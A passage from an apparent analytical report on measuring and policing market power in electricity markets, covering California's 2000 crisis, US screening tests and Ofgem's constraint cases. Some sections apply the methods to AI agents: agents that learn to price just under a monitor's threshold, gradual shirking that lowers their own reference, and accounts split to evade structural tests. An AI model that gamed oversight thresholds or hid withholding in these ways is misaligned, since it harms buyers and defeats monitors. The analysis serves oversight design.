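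Borenstein and colleagues compared the late summers of 1998, 1999 and 2000, when the price cap was $250. For a given level of demand on California's gas plants, margins were similar in all three years, so the 59% is not evidence that sellers started behaving differently in 2000. But in 2000 those plants had to supply 10,007 MW on average, compared with 5,690 MW a year earlier, mostly because imports had fallen by almost half. This gave sellers many more hours in which they could move the price. Marginal costs had also nearly tripled, so the same percentage margin was worth far more in dollars.

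The economists call their approach conservative because, when the data left them a choice, they usually took the option that raised their estimate of the competitive price. They assumed that sellers in other states offered power at cost. If some of those sellers charged more, the true competitive price was lower than they estimated. When a simulated hour ran short of power, they set the competitive price at the cap, although the actual price in such hours rarely reached it. They also kept the hours in which the actual price was below their benchmark, and let these offset the hours in which it was above.

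The economists treated hydroelectric plants similarly. The cost of using water now is the value of using it later, which nobody can observe directly, so they used each plant's actual output in the benchmark. Any departure from the best possible schedule raises costs more in the hours that lose water than it lowers them in the hours that gain it, so if the owners had scheduled their water badly, the benchmark was probably too high.

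Some errors could run the other way. The gap covers every failure of the market, including confusion and bad judgment by sellers or the people running the auctions. The $4.45 billion estimate has a standard error of $430 million, which accounts only for random plant breakdowns, not for mistakes in the cost data.

The 59% figure does not show whether firms colluded, a question Borenstein and colleagues set aside. Puller tested for collusion in the same market using each firm's output.

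### Plants that stood idle

*A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) built a similar benchmark from public data. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy at these prices, commissioned the research.

| 2000, $ per MWh | Actual average price | Benchmark from confidential data | Benchmark from public data |
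|---|---|---|---|
| June | 120.20 | 53.59 | 67.23 |
| July | 105.72 | 59.37 | 63.25 |
| August | 166.24 | 76.19 | 105.15 |
| September | 114.87 | 76.86 | 88.96 |

The two benchmarks differ by $29 in August, and one team's estimate moved by more than that. In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, Joskow and Kahn (2001) cut their August figure from $122 to $81, partly because they set aside less capacity for reserves, and they settled on $105 the following year. All of these estimates are well below the August price of $166, so they all support the finding of market power, but the size of the markup is much less certain than the table suggests.

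Joskow and Kahn also asked whether plants stood idle when they could have made money, because a benchmark doesn't show what any seller did to raise the price. They first checked that a firm could gain by holding back power on its own. In their example, a firm with 3,000 MW holds back half of it while everyone else offers power at cost. At high demand, this raises the price from $60 to $96. The firm earns $54,000 more per hour on the half it still sells and gives up $11,250 on the rest. At lower demand, the price rises by only $3, so the firm gains $4,500 but gives up $7,500.

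They then picked out the hours of June 2000 in which the price would have covered the cost of almost any gas plant, which required about $95 in southern California. They dropped the hours when the lines from south to north were full, which left 96 hours. In those hours, four owners in southern California could have produced 11,308 MW but produced 7,394 MW on average, a gap of about 3,900 MW. Dynegy ran at little more than half its capacity.

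Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because the operator pays some plants to stand ready in case others fail. It had 1,326 MW of these unused reserves in the area. Even if the four owners had provided all of them, nearly 2,600 MW would remain unexplained. Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion about northern California, where the reserves were larger than the gap.

The missing 2,600 MW is about 24% of the owners' capacity, and plants like these had historically been out of order about 7.5% of the time. Outages may still explain the gap. Some plants must have been out of order, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how many. When Joskow and Kahn excluded every unit that produced nothing in the hour in question, the June gap fell to 1,770 MW. Reserves could explain most of that remaining gap in June and all of it in August. When Joskow and Kahn excluded only units that had been off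 both that day and the day before, the June gap was 2,806 MW. The evidence for withholding is fairly strong in June and weaker in August.

The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan argued that engineering problems could account for the idle units. In their 2001 reply, Joskow and Kahn conceded that they couldn't prove any single outage was strategic. Plant operators had told them that declaring an outage is often a judgment call, because a plant with a minor fault can usually keep running at some risk. The owner's view of that risk may depend on how much it would gain from a higher price.

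Duke's output is the best evidence that other sellers withheld power deliberately. Duke seems to have sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price. In the same 96 hours it ran 3,134 of its 3,223 MW across the state. If real breakdowns had caused the other sellers' shortfall, they would have had to miss the one large seller with little to gain from them.

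Harvey and Hogan also pointed to emissions limits. If a plant may emit only so much in a year, running it in June uses up hours that might be worth more in August. Joskow and Kahn therefore restricted their 2001 analysis to June, when owners couldn't yet have known how high prices would stay. By late summer, emissions permits were an obstacle for some plants. With permits at $35 a pound, the dirtiest gas turbines cost more than $250 per MWh to run, which was above the price cap. About 400 MW of the August and September gaps may have been capacity that was too expensive to run.

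Ilias and Reynolds later used better data, which the sellers and the grid operator had produced during litigation over the crisis. They still found substantial withholding after accounting for most of the physical and economic limits on each plant in each hour. They had testified for the utilities and the state, so both of these studies of idle plants are by economists who worked for the buyers.

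### Start-up costs

In the simulations, a plant switches on at full power as soon as the price covers its running cost and switches off when it doesn't. Real plants are less flexible. Starting one typically costs between $100 and $7,000, and its output takes time to rise. An owner may run a plant at a loss overnight to avoid restarting it in the morning. The owner may also leave a plant off during a price spike that is too short to pay for the start, which looks just like withholding.

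In *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Mansur (2007) studied how much this matters in a market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and nearby areas. Until April 1999, sellers there had to offer their power at cost, so Mansur treated their behaviour in the summer of 1998 as competitive. He estimated how each of 130 generating units had responded to past, current and future prices, and used the results to predict what the units would have done in the summer of 1999 under the old rules. In 1998 the units actually started about five times a month. Mansur's model came close, while the on-off rule predicted nearly twelve.

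Production in the summer of 1999 cost 13% to 21% more than it would have under competition according to the on-off rule, but only 3% to 8% more according to Mansur's model. The on-off rule gives about 10% waste even for 1998, when the sellers had to offer at cost.

This corrects the estimate of waste, which in California was about $350 million of the $4.45 billion, but it doesn't show that the benchmark price was wrong. Ignoring these limits makes the simulated price too low in some hours and too high in others, and Mansur notes that the errors may partly cancel. For the summer of 1998, a simple benchmark for the same market averaged $25.93, only 11 cents below the actual price.

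Borenstein and colleagues had defended their estimate by adding up start-up costs in California, which came to about $39 million over the whole period, less than 1% of the market power they found. This defense is only partial, because start-ups explained at most 17% of the apparent waste in Mansur's data for 1998, and other limits, such as how fast a plant can change its output, probably explained much of the rest. The averages over a month or a summer still look sound, but the benchmark for a single hour is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

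### What the method needs from AI agents

To repeat this exercise with learning agents, a monitor mainly needs to know their costs. Researchers who simulate markets know the costs because they set them. In the market where each product costs $1 to make, a price of $1.80 means a margin of 44%.

That margin overstates what the agents achieved by coordinating, if they did. The Nash price of $1.47 already has a margin of 32%, so coordination can explain at most 33 of the 80 cents above cost. A monitor needs only the cost to measure the harm to buyers, but it also has to simulate firms that act alone to see what coordination might have added.

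Outside the laboratory, the method should work best for agents that sell something with a metered cost, such as computing time or goods bought at a known wholesale price. If an agent's costs are private, the monitor could put a copy of the agent in a simulated market so large that the copy can't affect the price. Such a seller does best by offering at cost, so the copy's offers are a rough guide to the agent's costs. They will overstate those costs if the agent has developed a habit of asking for more than cost.

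The estimate gets worse as opportunity cost makes up more of the total cost. Suppose a battery is fully charged at 5 p.m., when the price is $80, and its software forecasts a price of $120 at 7 p.m. Selling at 5 p.m. would mean giving up the $120, so the battery is right to wait. But if the 7 p.m. price will be $120 only because other sellers are holding back, and would be $50 under competition, then in a competitive market the battery should have sold at 5 p.m. To work out the battery's cost, the monitor must already know the competitive price, which it was trying to estimate from that cost.

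Borenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the actual output of California's reservoirs as given. This was reasonable because utilities that wanted low prices controlled most of the water. If the sellers under suspicion own the batteries, their withholding would count as competitive behaviour under the same method. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent saves part of a computing budget for later tasks, and there is usually no price forecast that anyone can check.

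When agents trade favours or information, there may be no usable measure of cost. Suppose an agent shares what it has found only with agents that have shared something with it. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so any refusal to share would count as withholding under the standard applied to power plants. But the agent may lose an advantage by sharing, and nobody has measured the value of that advantage. There is also no price to compare the loss with.

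Task effort is slightly easier to measure, because an operator can rerun a copy of the agent alone and see how much more work it does. The difference would resemble the gap between capacity and output in California. Joskow and Kahn, however, could tell that almost any working plant would have made money by running in hours when the price was above $95. An operator that finds an agent could have done more work has no comparable way to tell whether the extra work was worth doing.

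## Screening for sellers who could move the price

The fullest estimate of what market power cost California appeared in 2002, more than a year after the Power Exchange had closed. Monitors can't wait that long, so they rely on screens, which are simple, routine tests that flag cases for closer study but prove nothing by themselves.

### Why market shares mislead

Competition authorities often start with a concentration index. The best known, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. In the three-firm example, A, B and C each own 400 of the 1,700 MW, or 23.5%. If ten small producers own 50 MW each, the index is about 1,750. It doesn't change when demand rises from 750 to 850 MW, even though each large firm then gains the power to double the price.

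New England's market has the same problem. According to ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), by the grid operator's internal monitor, the four largest suppliers provided 42% of the power at peak times in both 2021 and 2025. Over those years, the share of five-minute intervals in which at least one supplier was indispensable to the grid rose from 18% to 33%. The region was importing less power and depending more on its own plants, a change that market shares didn't reflect.

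### Taking a seller out of the market

A better approach is to remove a seller and see whether the others could cover demand. Brown and colleagues give the usual formula, the residual supply index:

index = (total supply − the firm's supply) ÷ demand

If the index is below 1, the firm is pivotal, meaning that the others can't cover demand without it. A pivotal firm can ask for almost any price up to the cap. At a demand of 750 MW, the three-firm example gives:

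| Removed from the market | Supply left | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 MW | 1.73 |
| A and B | 900 MW | 1.20 |
| A, B and C | 500 MW | 0.67 |

A monitor that removes one firm at a time will clear all three, although together they are pivotal.

The index can also miss a firm that can raise the price alone, because it counts the small producers' $60 plants the same as the $30 ones. At 850 MW, A's index is 1.53, well above 1, yet A can raise the price from $30 to $60 without help. If the monitor counts only the $30 capacity, A's index is 1.07 at 750 MW and 0.94 at 850 MW, which correctly shows that A can raise the price alone at 850 MW but not at 750 MW. At 750 MW, this narrower index drops to 0.53 when A and B are both removed, which shows that the two firms together can double the price. But the monitor has to estimate every plant's cost to calculate it, which the simple version doesn't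 require.

### Three sellers at a time

PJM, the grid operator whose market Mansur studied, looks for groups directly. When a congested line cuts off part of the network, PJM tests each seller that could relieve the shortage together with the two largest other sellers:

index = (total supply − supply of the two largest others − the seller's supply) ÷ demand

A seller fails if the result is 1 or less, and PJM can then cap the seller's offer at an estimate of its cost. If the three-firm example were one of these local markets, A, B and C would all fail with a result of 0.67. A small producer with 50 MW would pass with 1.13, because the market could still cover demand without it and two of the large firms.

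The three-pivotal-supplier test considers sellers as a group even without evidence that they have acted together. Seller A fails even if it offers every megawatt at $30, and in a local market with only three sellers, all three fail. The number three reflects a judgment about how many sellers could plausibly withhold supply at once.

PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rates sellers' opportunity to move the price separately from their behaviour. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) rates the structure of local energy markets "not competitive" but the behaviour of participants "competitive". The average price rose by $16.99 per MWh in 2025, and the monitor's longer report, *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), attributes $1.20 of that to market power and $9.94 to fuel and similar costs. The longer report also warns that PJM's improved process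 for correcting offers can't work until the operator completes a software upgrade that is years late.

### Testing an offer and its effect

Several US operators use a conduct-and-impact test to find out whether a seller has used its ability to move the price. They check whether an offer is far above its normal level, then whether it moved the price. ISO New England's *Market Rule 1 Appendix A Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) describes a detailed version of the test. In the real-time market, the test applies mainly to pivotal sellers and to plants in constrained areas, where congestion limits outside supply.

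The monitor starts by setting a reference level for each block of a plant's offer. It uses the plant's offers that the operator accepted over the past 90 days, counting only days when the plant ran because it was cheap enough. The reference is the mean or median of those offers, whichever is lower, adjusted for changes in fuel prices. If the monitor can't calculate that, it averages the market price over the lowest-priced quarter of the hours in which the plant ran. If it can't calculate that either, it uses an estimate of the plant's costs. It also uses the cost estimate in several other situations, including whenever that estimate is higher than the other two figures.

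An offer fails the conduct test if it exceeds its reference by more than a set margin. Outside constrained areas, NYISO and New England both set the margin at 300% or $100, whichever is lower.

| New England's thresholds | Pivotal seller | Constrained area |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above the reference | 300% or $100, whichever is lower | 50% or $25, whichever is lower |
| Highest offer that passes with a $30 reference | $120 | $45 |
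| An offer of $61 | Passes | Fails |
| Allowed effect on the price | 200% or $100, whichever is lower | 50% or $25, whichever is lower |

If any offers fail, the software calculates the price twice, once with the offers as submitted and once with every failing offer cut to its reference. If the two prices differ by more than the impact threshold, the operator uses the lower offers. This part of the rules carries no fine.

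In the three-firm example, suppose A, B and C price their 451 spare megawatts at $61. The market has 950 MW more than it needs and each firm has only 400 MW, so none of them is pivotal and the general test doesn't apply. Even if it did, the offers would pass, because $61 is far below the $120 limit. In a constrained area, however, the $61 offers fail. The second calculation lowers the price from $60 to $30, and this $30 difference is twice the $15 that the rules allow. The operator cuts the offers to $30, which saves buyers $22,500 an hour.

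When several sellers hold back, it is important that the monitor correct all the failing offers at once. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW, and firms A, B and C each offer 250 MW at $30 and the rest at $61. If the monitor corrected only A's offer, there would be 900 MW at $30 and the price would stay at $60, so A's conduct would appear harmless. The same would happen if it corrected only B's offer or only C's. When the monitor corrects all three offers, there are 1,200 MW at $30 and the price falls to $30.

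If A reports a breakdown instead of raising its offer, New England's monitor applies a threshold of 10% of the plant's capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower. If A's 400 MW were one plant, the threshold would be 40 MW, and withholding 150 MW would far exceed it. Real breakdowns don't count, so the monitor has to check whether a reported breakdown is real, which Joskow and Kahn found is hard to do.

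### How often offers fail

New England's monitor counted 1.9 million asset hours in 2025, where an asset hour is one plant running for one hour. About 132,000, or 7%, failed a structural test, usually because the plant belonged to a pivotal seller. The operator replaced offers in only 399 asset hours, or 0.02% of the total.

ISO New England reports that the wide margin for pivotal sellers led to corrections in only 31 asset hours in 2025, although pivotal sellers account for more than 60,000 asset hours in a typical year. The margin is only 10% when the operator orders a plant to run at a particular level to solve a local problem, and the software replaced offers in 210 of 1,106 of those asset hours. Some of this difference may arise because an owner who knows that the operator needs its plant has more reason to overcharge.

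A low count could mean that sellers behaved well or that the thresholds were too loose to catch misbehavior. Other figures suggest that sellers mostly behaved well. The monitor estimates that offers above cost raised real-time prices by 5.9% in 2025, and that sellers withheld about 1.3% of capacity through high offers, and no more than that when supply was tight. But the markup figure depends on the accuracy of the monitor's cost estimates. It was minus 3.6% in 2023, so a few percentage points either way mean little.

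The monitor still wants stronger rules. It has recommended reviewing the thresholds, relying more on costs when setting references, and considering links between companies when testing for market power.

### Pricing just under the limit

Sellers can also use a published threshold to see how far they can raise prices without being flagged. Brown and colleagues cite a warning from Bushnell, one of the economists who measured California's markups, and his co-authors that a clear threshold makes it easier for firms to exercise market power just below it, alone or together. In New England, sellers can work out their limits because the rules are public and the monitor shows each seller its own reference levels.

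In a constrained area, A, B and C could offer their spare capacity at exactly $45 and pass the conduct test. The market price would be $45 instead of $30, and buyers would pay an extra $11,250 an hour, half the extra they pay when the price is $60. The operator would not calculate the impact, because no offer would have failed the conduct test.

Sellers can also move the limit, because the reference comes from their own past offers. This is the source of the bias that Brown and colleagues warn about. Suppose the operator regularly accepts A's upper block at $45 for 90 days. The reference for that block becomes $45 and the limit rises to $67.50, so the $61 offer that failed three months earlier now passes. A cost-based reference would prevent this, but New England's rules don't substitute one merely because it is lower.

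Changing the thresholds helps only briefly, because operators make the changes in public too. In 2026, ISO New England proposed a minimum of $3 per MWh for the impact threshold in its day-ahead market for reserves and similar services. Britain's licence rules forbid some generators from gaining an "excessive" benefit, a standard that is harder to get around but also harder to apply.

### Patterns in prices and bids

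Some screens need no cost data. Cartels often keep prices steadier than competition would, so authorities look for prices that vary unusually little. Brown and colleagues describe research on Brazilian petrol stations in which the variation of weekly prices within a city best predicted collusion. In Swiss procurement auctions, the most useful signs were the spread of the bids and the gap between the two lowest.

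Power prices are too volatile for a screen based on price variation to work well. If the price is $30 in 99 hours and spikes to $1,000 in one, the standard deviation is $97. If a cartel raises the price to $60 in the other 99 hours, the standard deviation only falls to $94. Without the spike, it is zero with or without the cartel. Dividing by the average price helps a little, but the screen still responds more to the spike than to the cartel.

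Clustering screens flag bids that are improbably close together. But firms with the same costs can also bid identically when they compete fully, as A, B and C do at $30 in the three-firm example. A related screen flags bids that still move together after the monitor adjusts for costs and demand. If the monitor adjusts for them incorrectly, a rise in the price of gas will make every gas plant's owner appear to be colluding.

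Comparing a suspicious market with a clean one is no easier, because neighbouring power markets differ in their rules, plants and demand. Comparing sellers within the same market is also hard, because small sellers have different incentives from large ones, and a large seller outside the cartel will change its offers in response to the cartel.

Brown and colleagues think examining the offers themselves is more promising. A monitor could look for a large quantity offered at low prices, followed by a sudden jump to a cluster of high prices, like the 749 MW at $30 and the 451 MW at $61. Colluding firms often bid this way, but so does C when it acts only for itself, so a monitor that finds this pattern still has to work out why the firm bid that way.

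Machine learning could combine many of these signs, but it usually needs examples of known cartels to learn from, and power markets have produced very few proven cases. Some researchers train their programs on simulated markets instead, so how well the programs work depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Grouping agents by what they share

Market monitors group power plants by who controls them, which usually means who owns them. NYISO's *ISO Market Power Mitigation Measures* (2024) presumes control when one company has an ownership or voting interest of at least 10% in another. That presumption wouldn't cover a company that writes the bidding software for two rivals but owns no part of either.

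The residual supply index works just as well for other groups. Suppose A, B and four of the small producers all use one supplier's autobidder, while C uses a competing product built on the same language model. The other six small producers set their offers by hand.

| Capacity grouped by | Largest group | Index at 750 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 400 MW | 1.73 |
| Software supplier | 1,000 MW | 0.93 |
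| Underlying model | 1,400 MW | 0.40 |

The arithmetic is simple, but the monitor needs a register that lists each agent's capacity, operator, supplier, model and model version. The register also needs dates, because an owner can switch models overnight. No single supplier can provide all of this, since each knows only its own customers.

An index of 0.40 means that the agents on one model could set the price if they all withheld supply, but it doesn't show that they would. Fish and colleagues found that the same model set quite different prices under different prompts, so grouping by model probably overstates the danger. Agents with the same operator deserve more suspicion, because one person can give them all the same instruction. The index is most useful for deciding which groups to test by forcing price cuts or varying the agents' inputs.

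The index is useful for agents that don't trade because it requires neither prices nor costs. Suppose a team of agents could do 120 hours of work before a deadline and must do 80, and agents on one model account for 70 of the 120. The index is (120 − 70) ÷ 80, or 0.63, so the team can't finish without them. The main weakness of this calculation is that the 120 hours is only an estimate.

The conduct-and-impact test is harder to adapt to these agents. An operator has no price or cost to use as the reference level, so it would probably have to use each agent's past behaviour instead. An agent that did slightly less work each week would then lower the standard for its future work, much as A raised its reference from $30 to $45.

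AI agents also make structural tests easier to evade. A power company can't improve its index much without selling a plant, but the operator of an AI agent could divide its business among ten accounts in a few minutes. Each account would look small unless the register showed who operated it.

### Agents that find the limit by themselves

A human trader who always offers at $44.90 in a constrained area has probably read the rules, but a learning agent can arrive at the same price without knowing that any rules exist.

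Suppose the agent controls the block of capacity that sets the price, and its reference level stays at $30. Its profit grows as it raises its offer, up to $45. Above that, the operator cuts the offer to $30 and the profit disappears. If the agent starts at $30 and adds $1 after each auction, it passes the limit after 16 increases, which take 80 minutes in a five-minute market. A simple program would then return to $45 and stay there, and nothing in its code or records would suggest that it intended to evade the test.

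A fixed limit is much easier for an agent to learn than the reactions of a rival that is also learning. The Q-learning programs that learned to punish each other needed hundreds of thousands of periods. New England's rules would slow the agent's learning somewhat, because a corrected offer in the real-time market stays corrected until the area has gone an hour without congestion. A fine for each failed offer would make experiments expensive, although the owner could train the agent in a simulation first. A language-model agent might not need to experiment at all if it can read the published rules and its own reference level.

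If several agents with similar costs find the limit separately, their offers will gather just below $45. A clustering screen would flag them, although each has only adapted to the same rule. The monitor could test for this by randomly assigning the agents different limits. If the cluster breaks up and each agent moves to its own limit, the shared limit was causing the cluster. A private platform could try this more easily than a grid operator, which has to publish its thresholds and apply them to everyone.

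## Enforcing a rule on outcomes in Britain's balancing market

Generators in Britain must not take an "excessive benefit" from a bottleneck in the grid. The energy regulator, Ofgem, decides case by case what is excessive, whereas a seller in New England can work out in advance how high an offer will pass. Between January 2023 and mid-2024, Ofgem used this rule to obtain £78.2 million from five companies, without having to show that any of them had coordinated with a rival.

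### Why a plant can profit from switching off

British generators sell much of their power in advance and tell the system operator, now called NESO, how much they plan to produce from each unit in each half-hour. These plans become final an hour before delivery. NESO then adjusts them through the Balancing Mechanism, where a generator submits an "offer", its price for producing more, and a "bid", its price for producing less.

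Producing less usually saves a gas plant money. Suppose a plant has sold 100 MWh at £50 per MWh and would spend £40 per MWh on fuel and emissions. If NESO tells it not to generate that power, the plant keeps the £5,000 from the sale and saves £4,000 in costs, while NESO finds the power elsewhere. If several plants could make the reduction equally well, they would compete to do it, and the winner would pay NESO close to £40 per MWh. NESO would put that money towards the replacement power.

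If the line out of the plant's area is full and NESO can relieve it only by turning down this one plant, the owner can bid £0 and keep the whole £4,000, or demand a payment on top. Consumers eventually cover the difference through their bills. The profit also gives companies a reason to run more plants behind the bottleneck, which makes the congestion worse.

### A limit on profit

The Transmission Constraint Licence Condition has applied to licensed generators since 2012. *Transmission Constraint Licence Condition* (2024), the enforcement guidance from the regulator, Ofgem, defines a generator's benefit as its profit, which is what it receives for reducing output plus the costs it avoids, minus the costs it incurs and the opportunities it gives up. The benefit is excessive if it is significantly greater than the profit the generator would have made without the constraint.

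A generator can break the rule without holding a dominant position or knowing that a constraint exists. It can do so even if NESO doesn't accept its bid, because an excessive bid can push NESO into a worse private deal with the same plant or a more expensive way of relieving the constraint. According to the guidance, groups of generators in one area often have market power. If three plants behind the same line all bid £0, Ofgem can judge each company's profit without asking whether they planned it together.

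A bid that only recovers reasonable costs can't be excessive. Beyond that, there is no fixed maximum, and Ofgem usually judges a generator's pricing over a year or more, because a single half-hour may be unusual. This leaves companies less room to price just under a limit, but they may not know they have gone too far until Ofgem contacts them.

Ofgem considered replacing the standard with an explicit cap on prices or profits. In its *Update on the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition call for input* (2025), it dropped the idea for the time being, along with proposals to extend the condition to offers and to contracts outside the Balancing Mechanism. Most of the 24 respondents, mainly generators and storage companies, had opposed the changes. The condition therefore still doesn't cover payments outside the mechanism, which have made up about 20% of NESO's balancing costs in recent years.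 Ofgem had already found that some of the pricing outside the mechanism may have been aimed at an excessive benefit, in areas where NESO needs particular plants to control the grid's voltage.

### The South Humber Bank case

Ofgem's *Notice of Decision to Impose a Financial Penalty* (2023) explains how the regulator applied the rule to EP SHB, the owner of a gas plant at South Humber Bank in Lincolnshire. The plant's capacity of about 1,350 MW gave it market power. If a fault had suddenly disconnected the plant, the grid's frequency could have fallen fast enough to disconnect small generators elsewhere. In Ofgem's view, the only practical and economical way to limit this risk was to reduce the plant's output.

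In October 2019, EP SHB began running South Humber Bank for longer, including overnight, so NESO had to turn it down far more often. The company also began bidding about £0, whereas its bids had previously followed the price of gas, like those of other gas plants. By the end of May 2021, NESO had accepted 2.9 million MWh of reductions from the plant, more than from any other generator in Britain.

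Ofgem compared South Humber Bank's bids with those of other large gas plants in the same half-hours. It used only bids that NESO had accepted for ordinary balancing and left out plants that often faced constraints, because those plants' prices might also have reflected market power. South Humber Bank's bids were more expensive and followed fuel costs less closely. Langage, another large gas plant with the same parent company, had not priced its bids this way.

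The plant's profit on these reductions also looked very large compared with its past margins, its profit targets and what other gas plants earned. Evidence from the company showed that it had based its bids mainly on a minimum of £0 and the most expensive bid it expected NESO to accept, and little on the cost of reducing the plant's output.

Ofgem then estimated what the company would have bid without the constraint. It calculated the plant's costs and savings from reducing output and added the average margin that unconstrained gas plants earned. It also allowed for some expensive bids that NESO would probably have accepted anyway. The difference between this estimate and the actual bids was £19.43 million, or less than £7 per megawatt-hour of reduced output. Ofgem stresses that this figure is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how often NESO would have told the plant to reduce output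 without the constraint.

This method is much simpler than the simulations of California's market, but it depends on the other plants competing. If they had coordinated to keep their margins high, the benchmark would have risen and EP SHB's profit would have looked less excessive.

### The company's reasons and the penalty

EP SHB said it hadn't known that a constraint was behind the reductions and had thought NESO wanted the plant to hold capacity in reserve. Even after learning about the frequency risk, it believed the condition covered only the three kinds of limit named in the text (overheating equipment, voltage and stability). But since a 2017 amendment, the text had listed those three only as examples.

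The company also argued that its prices couldn't be excessive because it had checked them against the most expensive bids that NESO accepted from other gas plants. Ofgem later explained in its guidance that the most expensive accepted bid is usually a bad guide to what a plant would earn without a constraint. If every company followed the highest bid it could find, prices could also rise together without any agreement. In the penalty notice, Ofgem raised a related concern that EP SHB's bids may have encouraged other generators to charge more, but it didn't estimate the effect.

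Ofgem found no evidence that EP SHB had intended to break the rule and accepted that it may not have known about the constraint. That made the breach less serious, but it was still a breach. NESO had publicly flagged most of the reductions as system management, which should have alerted the company. EP SHB's only written bidding policy was that traders should avoid negative bids, with limited exceptions.

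The company paid £23.63 million in total. This was the £19.43 million plus a deterrent of £4.2 million, which Ofgem had cut by 30% from £6 million because the company settled early. Formally, the penalty was £1, and the rest went to a fund that supports energy consumers.

The deterrent looks weak. Ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company that gained £19.43 million from breaking the rule and expected to pay £23.63 million if caught would profit on average if its chance of getting caught were below 82%.

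### Five cases against single firms

Ofgem lists all five actions in its announcement of the largest, against the Beatrice offshore wind farm.

| Company | Payment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Drax Pumped Storage | £6.12 million | Expensive bids to turn down its Cruachan station, January 2019 to July 2022 |
| SSE Generation | £9.78 million | Excessive benefit from reducing output |
| EP SHB | £23.63 million | Bids of about £0 that ignored savings on fuel |
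| Dorenell Windfarm | £5.53 million | Limit on bids that kept savings from consumers |
| Beatrice Offshore Windfarm | £33.14 million | Limit on bids that kept savings from consumers |

All five cases concern single firms using their own market power. None includes a finding of coordination, and the rule gave Ofgem no reason to look for it.

The two wind farms profited from their government contracts, which guarantee a fixed price for their power. Suppose that price is £150 per MWh and the market price is £250. A wind farm that generates receives £250 and repays £100. If NESO tells it not to generate, it keeps the £250 and repays nothing, so it gains £100. With competition, it would pay NESO most of that gain through its bid. Both companies had limited how much they would pay, so they kept much of the gain when market prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022.

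Ofgem criticised Beatrice for giving little thought to compliance. According to Ofgem's *Compliance of Beatrice Offshore Windfarm Limited with the TCLC*, the company had set part of its price by looking at other generators' bids, without trying to estimate its own costs.

Dorenell broke the rule even though it had considered the rule in detail and documented its method. It argued that higher bids could have led NESO to turn down wind power before gas. In *Compliance of Dorenell Windfarm Limited with the TCLC*, Ofgem accepts that this was possible in some conditions but says the rule exists only to prevent excessive profit. Dorenell paid 10% of its expected turnover for 2023, probably the most that Ofgem could have imposed after a formal investigation.

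### Withdrawing a plant at the last minute

The constraint rule covers bids to produce less. In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, some gas plant operators made large profits from offers to produce more. Ofgem (2025) describes the tactic in a review of balancing costs. An operator would schedule a plant to run through the evening peak in demand, then change its planned output to zero shortly before the plan became final.

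Many of these plants can't restart for several hours after switching off. If NESO let one stop in the early afternoon, it would also lose that plant for the evening, with little time to find a replacement. It therefore often had to pay a very high price to keep the plant running, including in hours when power wasn't scarce.

In October 2023, Ofgem introduced the Inflexible Offers Licence Condition. It applies to plants that must stay off for more than 60 minutes after stopping. If such a plant cuts its planned output to zero after the operational day begins at 5 a.m., the owner must not seek an excessive benefit from the plant's offers.

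Plants that announce their plans before 5 a.m. are exempt. Ofgem had considered covering them but feared, among other things, that owners would delay bringing plants back from repairs if their prices might break the rule. It also wanted to let prices rise in a real shortage when NESO had time to look for alternatives.

### 8 January 2025

The exemption proved expensive on a cold, still day in January 2025. Wind farms produced about 2,000 MW less than forecast, and faults had cut connections to continental Europe by 2,900 MW. NESO spent a net £20 million in the Balancing Mechanism that day, compared with a daily average of £4.6 million in 2024. Three gas plants received slightly over £19 million of that £20 million.

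The two best-paid plants had told NESO before the operational day that they would run in the morning and stop at about 1 p.m. NESO paid them between £2,900 and £5,750 per MWh to keep running so that they would be available in the evening. The third plant, which interrupted a planned outage, received £600.

Ofgem called some of the prices "extremely high" but found no breach. The two best-paid plants had given notice in time, and the third had never withdrawn a plan to generate.

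Two weeks later, on 22 January, many gas plants tried the same schedule and pricing. The supply of power improved during the day, and the plants that had held back earned much less than those that had sold their output in advance. A monitor might suspect an agreement when so many plants hold back on the same day, but copying a profitable example would explain it just as well. Learning agents that see the same public prices could copy each other much faster.

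### What Ofgem's review found

In November 2025, Ofgem compared the last winter before the new condition with the two that followed. It looked at days when the forecast surplus of capacity fell below 5,000 MW during the evening peak. The margins below are what a gas plant earned per MWh after fuel and carbon costs.

| October to March | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a small surplus | 51 | 23 | 30 |
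| Late withdrawals by plants that NESO then kept running | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| Cost of those plants' offers | £23 million | Under £3 million | Under £3 million |
| Average margin on those offers | £421 | £75 | £82 |
| Times a gas plant chose the day before not to run | 147 | 69 | 126 |
| Cost of offers from plants that chose this | £87 million | £14 million | £36 million |

The condition seems to have lowered prices without stopping the tactic. At least one plant withdrew late on about a third of days in each winter, but the margins fell by around 80%. Ofgem estimates that consumers saved £17 million over the two winters.

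There is only one earlier winter for comparison, so some of the fall may reflect calmer markets. The exempt plants faced the same weather and shortages, but their margins didn't fall consistently. Those margins were highest in 2022–23 for October, February and March, but for the other three months they were highest in one of the later winters. This makes it more likely that the new condition caused the fall among the plants it covers.

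It is less clear whether owners moved to the exempt tactic. Day-ahead decisions not to run averaged about 2.9 per day in the first winter, 3.0 in the second and 4.2 in the third. Ofgem considers the evidence inconclusive but doesn't rule out a shift. Deciding a day ahead is also riskier for the owner, as 22 January showed.

Ofgem said it would consider further action if high prices continued. NESO has since asked for views on requiring each generator's final plan to match the power it has sold, according to *Ofgem and NESO consult on market reforms*, a summary by the energy technology company GridBeyond. Under that rule, a plant that had sold its evening output would have to buy the power back before it could plan to produce nothing. This would make a late withdrawal more expensive, but it wouldn't affect a plant that had never sold its evening output.

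### When competition law needs an agreement

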